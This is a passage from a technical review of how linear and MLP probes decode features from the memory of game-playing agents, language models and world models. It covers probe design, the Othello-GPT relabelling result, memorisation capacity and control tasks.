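The random draw can instead make a feature easier to read from the LSTM output than from what the later layers receive. Suppose a yes-or-no feature moves the mean of one component of z up or down by one standard deviation and affects nothing else in z. A linear probe on the LSTM output could read the feature perfectly, but the later layers receive only the noisy draw, and no method could read the feature from that draw with more than 84% accuracy. The probes in the Capture the Flag study also read the slower LSTM, whose output affects the action only through the faster one. A feature that is linearly available in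 the slower LSTM may therefore need further processing before it can affect an action.

Liu and colleagues state in the preprint that the football agent samples its motor intention from a Gaussian policy, but they do not specify whether a single linear layer or several nonlinear ones turn the LSTM state into that Gaussian. The fixed controller that follows is an MLP with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, so the complete path from memory to joints is nonlinear either way. But the controller does not observe the ball or the other players, and it learned from motion capture that did not track the ball, so the agent is unlikely to work out there who is closest to the ball. The step from the LSTM state to the Gaussian therefore matters more, and without its details readers can't check whether a linear probe was the right comparison.

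### Matching the probe to the policy head

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe used to estimate how much information a component could extract should have exactly the same architecture as that component. If the component is a linear layer followed by a softmax, this gives the usual linear probe. Alain and Bengio had this case in mind, since the last layer of a classifier usually has this form.

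Pimentel and colleagues tested the rule on language models built from attention heads, which set how strongly each word in a sentence draws on each other word. They trained a probe with the form of an attention head, starting from fresh weights, to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90%, from the language model BERT. When they forced two of the probe's weight matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes had in effect done, it extracted only 23 bits. A probe simpler than the component it stands for can therefore underestimate the information that component could use, as a linear probe might for a nonlinear policy head.

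None of the attention heads that BERT had actually learned computed weights that strongly resembled grammatical trees. A matched probe therefore gives only an upper limit on what a component uses. For a policy head, this limit may be loose, because the head has to choose among all the agent's actions with the same number of hidden units that a probe can devote to one feature.

The recurrent state also feeds into the next memory update. An LSTM takes weighted sums of its previous output and its new input, passes them through nonlinear functions, and multiplies some of the results. It can compute a product such as uv in one step and store it where a linear head can use it. This would delay the football agent by 30 milliseconds and the Capture the Flag agent, which acts 15 times a second, by about 67. So even an agent with a strictly linear head may lose little by storing a feature in nonlinear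 form, unless it has to react immediately.

| What reads the state | Matching probe |
|---|---|
| One linear layer, as in Hausknecht and Stone's Atari agent | A linear probe |
| A linear map, a random draw and nonlinear layers, as in Capture the Flag | The same stages with fresh weights, trained to predict the feature |
| The football agent's Gaussian policy | Unknown, because the preprint does not specify the layers |
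| The next LSTM update | One LSTM step with fresh weights, then a linear readout |

A small gap between high linear and MLP probe scores is evidence that the agent's head can easily access the feature, even if the head is nonlinear, provided that it receives the part of the state that the probe uses. If a linear probe reads a feature well, a nonlinear head normally could too, since its hidden units can pass on a weighted sum. A large gap shows that the feature is hard for a linear head to access, but not that it is hard for a nonlinear one.

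### The same positions with a different goal

The gap also depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Suppose two players stand on a line at positions a and b, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the recurrent state stores both numbers. If the goal is at 0, the feature "player A is nearer to the goal" is true when a² < b².

A linear rule through the origin classifies each input by the sign of w₁a + w₂b. Reversing the signs of both positions reverses the rule's output but leaves both distances, and so the correct answer, unchanged. The rule is therefore correct on exactly one input in each such pair, or 50% of the time. By the same symmetry, the best logistic regression fit has zero weights, so it also does no better than chance.

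A rule with a constant can do a little better. Take the rule that answers "player B" if a > 1/2 and "player A" otherwise. A position above 1/2 occurs a quarter of the time, and B is then nearer with probability 3/4 on average. In the remaining three-quarters of cases, A is nearer with probability 7/12 on average. The total is

1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 7/12 = 0.1875 + 0.4375 = 62.5%

No other cut-off on *a* alone does better. Comparing the squares always gives the right answer. An MLP with four hidden units does too, since it can compute |*a*| as ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(−*a*) and |*b*| in the same way.

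Now move the goal to −1, the end of the line, and leave the state unchanged. Both players are to the right of the goal, so A is nearer exactly when a < b, and a linear rule is always right. For a goal at any position g, A is nearer when

(a − b)(a + b − 2g) < 0

The rule a < b is right whenever a + b > 2g, which becomes more likely as the goal moves towards the end of the line.

| Position of the goal | Accuracy of the rule a < b | Accuracy of comparing squared distances |
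|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| −1/2 | 87.5% | 100% |
| −1 | 100% | 100% |

A linear–MLP gap depends on both the feature and the state, so a researcher who asks about slightly different features can get a different impression of the same agent. The agent's memory is the same in all three rows, so it makes little sense to call it efficient in the last row and inefficient in the first. If the state stored the distances |a| and |b| instead, the question about a goal at 0 would become linear, but a linear probe could no longer recover which side of the goal a player was on.

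### Probes between linear and MLP

In the nearer-player example, the linear probe fails only because it can't square its inputs. A natural next step is a probe that can use squares and products of its inputs but nothing more complicated. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical reason to prefer this kind of probe.

Lee and Kondor start from the idea that the numbers in a hidden state are partly arbitrary. If a linear layer reads the state h, someone could replace h with Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector, and adjust the layer's weights and biases so that its outputs stay the same. This replacement is an affine change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should be stable under such changes, meaning that for every probe in the family there is another that gives the same scores in the new coordinates.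 Linear probes meet this condition, but thresholds on a single unit, which both DeepMind studies also tried, do not, because A can spread one unit's value across many.

They then require the family to be shallow, meaning that it is a finite-dimensional linear space. Every probe's score, before any conversion to a probability, is therefore a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that the only families meeting both conditions, apart from the one containing only zero, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of units.

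To see why the families grow in this way, suppose a stable family contains a². Replacing a with a + b gives (a + b)², and subtracting a² and b² leaves 2ab, so the family must also contain products. Replacing a with a + 1 and subtracting a² leaves 2a + 1, and further shifts give a and the constants separately. The family therefore contains every polynomial of degree 2. If the family contains ReLU(a) instead, each shift gives a function with a bend in a new place, and no finite list of functions can generate them all.

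MLPs of a fixed width are stable under affine changes of coordinates because their first layer can absorb any such change, so the theorem does not show that MLP probes depend on the choice of coordinates. They fail the second condition, because the sum of two MLPs with 512 hidden units each generally needs 1,024.

The argument for requiring affine stability also has limits. Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks with linear final layers give identical output scores for every input, an invertible linear map relates their last hidden states (an affine one if the layers include constants). The proof assumes that the hidden states span the whole space and that the readout matrix has full rank, which requires at least as many outputs as hidden units. Language models usually meet the second requirement because they have an output for every word or word fragment in a large vocabulary. A game-playing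 agent often has far fewer actions than hidden units. Two such agents can then have identical outputs while their states differ arbitrarily along directions that the head ignores. The theorem about polynomials still holds for these agents, but the argument for requiring affine stability is weaker, and weaker still if the head is nonlinear.

A degree-2 probe for a yes-or-no feature is

p = σ(hᵀQh + w · h + b)

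where Q holds a weight for each square and each product. It solves the two-unit example with the single term uv and the nearer-player example with b² − a². The cost is its size. With 4,096 units it has about 8.4 million parameters, four times as many as the 512-unit MLP probe, so it is not a small step up from a linear probe. Lee and Kondor reduce the number by building the quadratic part from a few products of two weighted sums. With one such product and a full linear part, the probe needs only about 12,300 parameters. On a task that required comparing information across words, they found that one product improved AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over a linear probe in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes.

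For a game-playing agent, a degree-2 probe could help explain a gap between the linear and MLP probes. If it matches the MLP, products of pairs of units account for what the linear probe misses, and a head or memory update that can multiply could compute them. If it does no better than the linear probe, the MLP is using something more complicated. "Ball in away half" would be a good feature to try, because a degree-2 probe could in principle classify it perfectly from the football agent's raw observations. Running the same probe on the LSTM state would test whether the agent has left some of the necessary products uncomputed.

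## Linear and nonlinear decoding in other game-playing systems

Researchers have decoded game state from many kinds of network, but they have rarely fitted both linear and MLP probes to the memory of a reinforcement-learning agent. Two studies from 2019 each used only one kind of probe. Most studies that compare the two use networks trained to predict moves or images. In the best-known comparison, on the board game Othello, a large performance gap between linear and MLP probes disappeared when researchers changed the labels.

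### MLP decoders on OpenAI Five

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained MLPs on the LSTM state of the Dota 2 agent to test whether it planned ahead. The MLPs predicted future events, such as the team destroying a tower or a player reaching a certain part of the map. Earlier work had mostly used linear classifiers to test what information an agent's network encoded about the current state of a game.

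Training processed games in slices of 34 seconds (256 timesteps), and many of these events lay beyond the end of a slice. The researchers therefore used a label that rises as an event approaches:

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

Here xₜ is 1 if the event is about to happen and 0 otherwise. An event T timesteps away gives a label of γᵀ, which is about 0.6 for an event a minute away. At the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction replaces the unknown yₜ₊₁. Labels for rewards use a discounted sum instead of the maximum.

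Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They measured recall and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right). Predictions of the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000. They take the results as evidence that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

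The results are better evidence of prediction than of planning, because the decoders also predicted what the enemy would do, which the agent cannot plan. An MLP can also do some of the forecasting itself. If the LSTM state holds the positions of all the characters, a hidden layer might be enough to infer that five of them are converging on a tower. A linear probe on the same state would have helped to separate the agent's forecasts from the decoder's. A decoder on the raw observations, which Berner and colleagues put at about 16,000 values per timestep, would have shown what the LSTM added. The study includes neither, and it does not give the size of the MLPs.

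A linear probe might well have had some success, because the LSTM state feeds both the agent's policy and its estimate of future reward, and that reward includes events such as characters dying and collecting resources. Training therefore favours a state from which a fairly shallow readout can forecast such events.

### Linear probes on Atari agents

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used linear probes and no MLPs. They built labels for 22 games from the 128 bytes of memory in which the original programmers stored facts such as the ball's position. Each fact has its own probe, which reads 256 activations and chooses one of the byte's 256 possible values. Such a probe has about 66,000 parameters, so linear probes are not always small. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others.

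Most of the study concerns networks that learn from images without reward. In an appendix, Anand and colleagues also probe agents they trained for 50 million frames with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that also trained OpenAI Five). The linear probes did worse on these agents than on a network with random weights, with a mean F1 score of 0.27 compared with 0.38. Always guessing the most common value scored 0.11. The agents scored lower than the random network in 20 games, the same in Asteroids and higher only in Tennis.

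An agent could play well even when the probe scored low. The researchers' PPO agent for Pong averaged 21 points, the most that a player can win by, yet the probe's F1 score on Pong was 0.09. This is probably because the probe had to predict the exact value of each byte, and F1 counts a guess that is one pixel off as completely wrong. To play well, the agent mainly needs to know whether to move its paddle up or down. These agents choose their actions with a single linear layer on top of the probed activations, so a linear probe matches the policy head well, but the labels are more detailed than choosing an action requires.

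The low scores are ambiguous because there is no MLP probe, as with the self-play baseline in Capture the Flag. Anand and colleagues call the results preliminary. The agents also have no recurrent state, so the probes measure only what the network extracts from its current input, not memory.

### A large gap in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* trained a transformer, named Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C5, D6" with a legal move. The network was never given the board as input, and its training did not reward winning. After it had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

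The researchers then fitted probes to the 512 activations after each of the network's eight layers. For each of the 64 squares, a probe classified the square as black, white or empty. As controls, they probed a network with random weights and one trained on about 112,000 games between human experts. The table gives the lowest error each probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe's error | MLP probe's error |
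|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on randomly generated games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The random network is a control because a strong enough MLP could in principle work out the board from traces of the moves in the activations. If the MLP were doing this, it would also do well on the random network, but there it barely beats the linear probe. Across 100 fits with different random seeds, the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance in the fitting does not explain the gap either.

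*Emergent World Representations* concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", which was reasonable given those controls. That nonlinearity would have made the representation inefficient by the football study's criterion.

### The same network with different labels

Nanda overturned this conclusion in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) give the full account in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, which uses the same trained network. They relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then identified the contents of each square almost perfectly.

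| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely label for that square and move number | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the two-unit example. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when s × t = +1, and only the MLP can compute that product.

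This also explains why the linear probe's accuracy on black and white was about 75%. About 53% of the squares in the original study's data are empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first round of attention. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score 53% plus half of 47%, or about 76%. The linear probes in the two studies scored 75% and just under 80%, so they had learned very little about colour.

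A linear probe fails on the black-and-white labels only because it has to cover both players' turns. When black is about to move, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe fitted to those positions alone would decode colour well. A probe fitted to white's turns alone would also succeed, but the signs of its weights would be reversed, so a single probe fitted to both has to average two opposite rules.

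Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the directions that their probes found. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors without the added direction and 0.10 with it. The original study's method, which adjusts activations step by step until the MLP probe's output changes, averaged 0.12 errors. Adding a vector therefore worked as well as editing through the nonlinear probe.

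Even here, a network may not use information that can be decoded linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions of the network and found that one with a single layer represents the board linearly but does not use that representation to choose its moves. In the full-sized network, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left.

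### What a large gap can show

The reversal means that a finding of inefficiency is provisional. A low linear score next to a high MLP score holds only for the feature as the researcher defined it, as the nearer-player example showed. A high linear score on new games, however, establishes that the feature is linearly available, and no later experiment on the same network will change that.

However, researchers can't choose labels entirely freely. If any function of the activations counted as a feature, every network would be efficient at representing something, such as the sign of its seventh unit. "Mine" and "yours" are better replacements for the colour labels because they are ordinary facts about the game and, together with whose turn it is, determine the colours. The network also needs them for its task, since the rule for a legal move is the same for both colours and depends only on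 which discs belong to the player who is moving. Nanda and colleagues admit that the choice seems obvious in hindsight.

There is sometimes no single right choice of feature to probe for. Nanda and colleagues write that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a perfect model of physics in which one neuron stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity.

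The same caution applies to the football agent's 16 features with significant gaps. Liu and colleagues labelled players relative to the agent (itself, its teammate and its opponents), the kind of label that worked in Othello. If the agents had played for both a red and a blue team, and the label had been "a red player is closest to the ball", the same memory might have shown a much larger gap. But features such as which half the ball is in describe the pitch from outside, while the agent observes everything from its own position and heading. Researchers could try labels that describe the ball and the goals relative to the agent before calling its representation of those features inefficient.

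### World models of Breakout and Pong

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so that the agent can learn with less real experience. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 symbols and predicts the next ones with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates images by removing noise with a UNet, a network that compresses an image to a narrow middle layer (the bottleneck) and then expands it.

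The linear probe was ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and the MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. Zhang fitted both to 10,000 frames per game and measured R², the share of variance explained, with fivefold cross-validation. An R² below zero means the probe did worse than always guessing the mean. The table shows the results for Breakout at each probe's best layer.

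| Feature | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Zhang concludes that both models represent the state of the game approximately linearly. The two lower rows, for the paddle and the score, add little support because probes on raw pixels already predict both almost perfectly. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence because probes on the pixels fail to predict it, while a linear probe on IRIS reaches 0.85 and the MLP adds only 0.06. Most of that 0.85 comes from the part of IRIS that turns images into symbols, where a linear probe already reaches 0.83. For the ball's vertical position,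 the two probes on IRIS differ by only 0.01 but both score below 0.6, the same pattern as in the football study.

Zhang's summary gives the gap between the linear and MLP probes as 0.06 or less. This is true of IRIS, but the table shows a gap of 0.10 for DIAMOND. The DIAMOND figure evidently compares scores from different layers. The linear probe did best at the bottleneck, where the gap was 0.04, while the MLP reached 0.91 at a later layer, where the linear probe scored −0.27. Comparing each probe's best score therefore hides the much larger gap at the later layer.

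Even that disagreement is hard to interpret. A linear probe can always predict the mean by setting its weights to zero, so the best possible linear probe cannot have a negative R² on data like those it was fitted to. A score of −0.27 on held-out frames means the fitting went wrong, perhaps because the layer has many activations relative to the number of frames. The linear probes also scored about −0.5 on control data with shuffled labels, where a well-regularised probe should score about zero. Overfitting by the linear probe may therefore explain some of the gap at that layer. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95.

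Scores were higher overall in Pong, and the gaps between the linear probe and the MLP were smaller. For ball position, the linear probe scored 0.97 and the MLP 0.995 on IRIS, and they scored 0.98 and 0.99 on DIAMOND.

Zhang also shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along each linear probe's weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Larger shifts caused larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions. The test is much weaker than the one in Othello, because pushing activations further in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also does not show that the predicted ball moved the way the shift implied, whereas Nanda and colleagues checked for the specific moves that should have become legal. Shifting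 along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting along the ball's directions. This result is more informative, although it may partly reflect differences in how strongly the activations vary along each direction.

### Positions, velocities and time windows

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three world models on simple physical control tasks. One task, CartPole, is to swing a pole upright by moving the cart it hangs from. DreamerV3 has a recurrent state and learns from images and reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward and from predicting its own future activations, and LeWM learns only from such predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained two versions of each model, one on images and one on the true positions and velocities.

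They fitted three kinds of probe:

- linear regression on the activations at one timestep;
- an MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units on the same activations;
- the same MLP on three consecutive timesteps joined together, for the image version of LeWM only.

The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the episodes and tested them on the rest. As a control, they gave an MLP the true state as input but trained it on shuffled targets, and they expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the control's. In most conditions, the MLP probes' errors were 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. The study compares linear and MLP probes only in a bar chart, so its text doesn't include the figures needed to calculate the gap between them.

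Velocities are harder to decode from image-trained models because a single image does not show motion. The velocity errors in CartPole show how much decoding velocity depends on access to earlier images.

| Model | True state as input | Images | One image at a time, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.3% | 9.5% | not applicable |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.2% | 11.5% | 131% |
| LeWM | 0.7% | 10.2% | 130% |

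When only one image was available, probing the models' activations for velocity did no better than the shuffled control. A more powerful probe would not help, because the information is missing. A longer window might help, since velocity is roughly the change in position divided by the time between images. If positions can be decoded linearly at each timestep, a linear probe on two timesteps could decode velocity. The three-timestep MLP has both a longer window and a hidden layer, so its advantage over a single-timestep linear probe could not be attributed to the hidden layer alone. A fair comparison would use a linear probe on the same three timesteps.

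Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had the probes for angles predict the sine and cosine of each angle, then calculated the angle from these. A raw angle jumps from 360 degrees to 0 at the end of each turn, and no weighted sum of smoothly varying activations can reproduce that jump, so a linear probe's failure on the raw angle would have shown little about the model.

Two further experiments address whether a gap between linear and MLP decoding affects performance in practice. In the first, the researchers replaced the learned model with a CartPole simulator and scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function. Linear decoding of the true state became poor, while MLP decoding stayed perfect. Task reward fell when the researchers added noise to the simulated physics, but it did not vary with the linear score, because a planner that can undo the scrambling loses nothing from a nonlinear representation.

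In the second experiment, the researchers passed the true state through zero to three layers of mixing before LeWM received it, and trained a new model each time. LeWM's controller solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three. According to the appendix, the nonlinear function comes between layers, so a single layer is purely linear. The controller therefore succeeded exactly when the input was a linear transformation of the true state, even though the input contained the same information in every case. This supports the idea behind representational efficiency, that the form of information affects how well a network learns from it. However, the experiment concerns the form of a model's input, whereas a policy head that trains together with its agent's memory can adapt to whatever form the memory takes.

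### A language-model agent on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, as it moved through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal. They did not train it for this task. They gave it the whole grid as text, with one token (the unit of text the model processes) per square, and asked for one move at a time. They fitted probes to activations from before and after the model's written reasoning.

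The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the agent and the goal close to their true positions. Arghal and colleagues report that the model encodes this map nonlinearly. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded map. Activations from before the reasoning held more information about the layout and later moves, while those from after it mainly encoded the next move. A gap between linear and MLP probes at one of these points may therefore not hold at the other, even for the same grid and feature.

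The Othello result is a reason to be cautious about the word "nonlinearly" here. A map of the whole grid is only one way to label what the model might represent. The positions of the goal and the nearest walls relative to the agent would be useful for choosing a move, and a linear probe might decode them more easily. The model also has access to the full text of the grid at every step, so it has less need to keep a complete map in its activations than an agent with only a recurrent state.

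### How few are recurrent agents trained by reward

The rows in this table use different measures, so the linear and MLP scores are comparable only within a row. The table includes the football agent for reference.

| System | Learned from | Recurrent state? | Feature and measure | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football agent | Reward | Yes | 39 game features, mean balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 |
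| OpenAI Five | Reward | Yes | Future events, F1 and recall | Not tried | Improved during training |
| Atari PPO agents | Reward | No | Game variables, mean F1 | 0.27 | Not tried |
| Othello-GPT | Lists of legal moves | No | Black, white or empty, accuracy | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Othello-GPT | Lists of legal moves | No | Mine, yours or empty, accuracy | 99.6% | Not reported |
| IRIS | Predicting images | No | Ball's horizontal position in Breakout, R² | 0.85 | 0.91 |
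| DIAMOND | Predicting images | No | Ball's horizontal position in Breakout, R² | 0.81 | 0.91, at another layer |
| DreamerV3 | Images and reward | Yes | CartPole velocities from images, error relative to control | Chart only | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Text, with no training on the task | No | Map of the grid | Lower | Higher |

Like the football agent, OpenAI Five is recurrent and learned from reward alone, but the study above did not fit linear probes to it. The Sokoban agents are also recurrent and learned from reward, but the main evidence about them comes from linear probes and interventions. DreamerV3 is the closest of the remaining systems, but it also learns to reconstruct images, so it may store details that an agent trained on reward alone would not.

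The difference matters because a transformer such as Othello-GPT can attend to every earlier move, while a recurrent agent has to store whatever it will need in one vector. We don't know whether this pushes recurrent agents towards simpler or more tangled representations. The football study's comparison of the two probes on 39 features remains the most direct one for recurrent agents.

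## How a powerful probe can create or hide a gap

The football study's average gap of 0.03 is a difference between two fitted classifiers, so it depends on the MLP and its training as well as on the agent. An MLP probe can create a gap by computing the feature itself or by memorising labels. It can also hide a gap if it is too small, badly trained or short of data. Researchers have developed several checks for these errors, mostly on language models, and some must be adapted before they can be used on an agent's memory.

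### Computing the feature or memorising it

In the two-unit example, the MLP probe gets a perfect score by combining u and v itself. The agent may never combine them, so the score doesn't show that the agent has worked out whether it is in the same half as the ball.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, may have found a real case of this in ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They trained linear and MLP probes to label each word's part of speech. The MLP often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a kind of mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest the MLP separately detects that a word is a name and that it looks plural, then combines the two. If so, the combination comes from the probe and not from ELMo.

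A probe can also memorise labels case by case instead of learning a rule. Testing on new games catches most of this, but not when situations recur. If an agent opens every game the same way, a large MLP could memorise what usually follows that opening, which would raise its score on new games.

### How an MLP can miss a gap

An MLP with a single hidden unit is limited to the same flat boundaries as a linear probe, so it can't exceed 75% accuracy on the two-unit example either. Two hidden units are enough for that example, but a feature that combines many parts of the state may need a much wider layer. Finding the right combination is also harder in a large state. If u and v are two units out of 4,096, there are about 8.4 million pairs the MLP might combine, and an MLP trained on few games may fit coincidences in other pairs first.

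*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared logistic regression with an MLP of only 20 hidden units on BERT activations. One task was to detect whether two words in a sentence had swapped places. Even with about 65,600 training examples and 16,400 test examples, the researchers could not reliably tell the two probes apart on this task, though they could on another task, predicting sentence length. A wider MLP might still reveal a gap on the word-swap task.

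An MLP probe is clearly a poor fit when it scores worse than a linear probe that it could have copied. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models trained on artificial sequence tasks, reports scores of 0.560 for a linear probe and 0.525 for an MLP on the same target. One precaution is to start the MLP as a copy of the fitted linear probe and keep the version that scores best on separate validation games.

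A researcher can use a planted label to test whether the MLP would have found a gap if one existed. The researcher takes two random weighted sums of the agent's real states, shifts each to be positive half the time, and labels a timestep 1 when both sums have the same sign. If the sums are roughly symmetric and unrelated, a linear probe will score about 0.5 and a well-trained MLP should score close to 1. An MLP that reaches only 0.6 with the same games and settings could easily miss a gap on a real feature.

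### How many random labels each probe can fit

Linear probes can memorise too. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings a linear classifier can fit exactly. Take N points with no special alignment among them and a classifier with d weights, including the constant. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the points "yes" or "no", and the classifier can fit this many of them:

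C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of n.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Suppose a flat surface separates N labelled points, and add one more point. If some separating surface passes through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to one. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one weight, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings lead to two. Therefore

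C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

A single point has two possible labels, and applying this rule repeatedly from that case gives the formula. The two-unit example has four points and three weights, so a linear probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. It cannot fit "u and v are equal" or its opposite.

Dividing C(N, d) by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a linear classifier can fit a random labelling. This equals the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses, which is exactly one half when N = 2d. Cover therefore puts the capacity at two labels per weight, or 8,194 random labels for a linear probe on a 4,096-unit state. For a probe of this size, a perfect fit almost always exists with 5% fewer labels and almost never with 5% more.

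Liu and colleagues sampled 500,000 timesteps, of which threefold cross-validation leaves about 333,000 for fitting. If their LSTM had 4,096 units, the linear probe would have 81 training labels per weight, far too many to memorise. Fitted by least squares to random labels, it would get roughly 54% right on the training timesteps and 50% on new games. On a dataset of 7,500 timesteps, the same probe could fit random labels perfectly. Even in the football data, a label that stays the same throughout each game has only 512 values, one per game, and the linear probe could easily memorise those.

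An MLP can memorise far more. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can pass through any 4,096 chosen states and miss all the others, again assuming no special alignment. Let s = w · h + b be zero on that surface. Three hidden units then produce a narrow bump along it:

ReLU(s + ε) − 2 ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − ε)

The bump has height ε on the surface and is zero wherever s is more than ε from zero. If ε is small enough, the bump picks out only the 4,096 chosen states. Random labels on 333,000 timesteps would include about 167,000 positives, which 41 bumps could cover, so an MLP with 123 hidden units could fit every label. Ordinary training might not find this solution, but because it exists, having hundreds of thousands of samples doesn't rule out memorisation by an MLP.

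### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. For part-of-speech labelling, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and used that label for every occurrence of the word. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The same words recur in held-out sentences, so memorising improves accuracy there too. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

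They also tested the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. For this they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
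| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | Bilinear, with weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency | MLP, with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 on the control task, so its ability to memorise barely improved its score on the real task. The MLP's low selectivity therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the two probes score alike on that task. It would matter more if the MLP had scored several points higher, since memorisation could then explain the difference.

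On the dependency task, the MLP led by 3.3 points with default settings, but the bilinear probe led by 0.5 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Hewitt and Liang chose to improve selectivity. Weight decay improved the bilinear probe by 2 points, so part of the original gap came from overfitting by this simpler probe. A larger MLP with two hidden layers still reached 92.8% after similar tuning, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo contains some grammatical information that a bilinear probe cannot access. Dropout, the most common way to constrain probes at the time, did little to improve the MLPs' selectivity.

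Control tasks can't reveal when a probe computes the feature itself using a simple rule. An MLP with two hidden units would do badly on almost any control task because it has little capacity to memorise, yet it computes uv perfectly. High selectivity is therefore evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show that the agent computed the feature.

### A control task for a recurrent state

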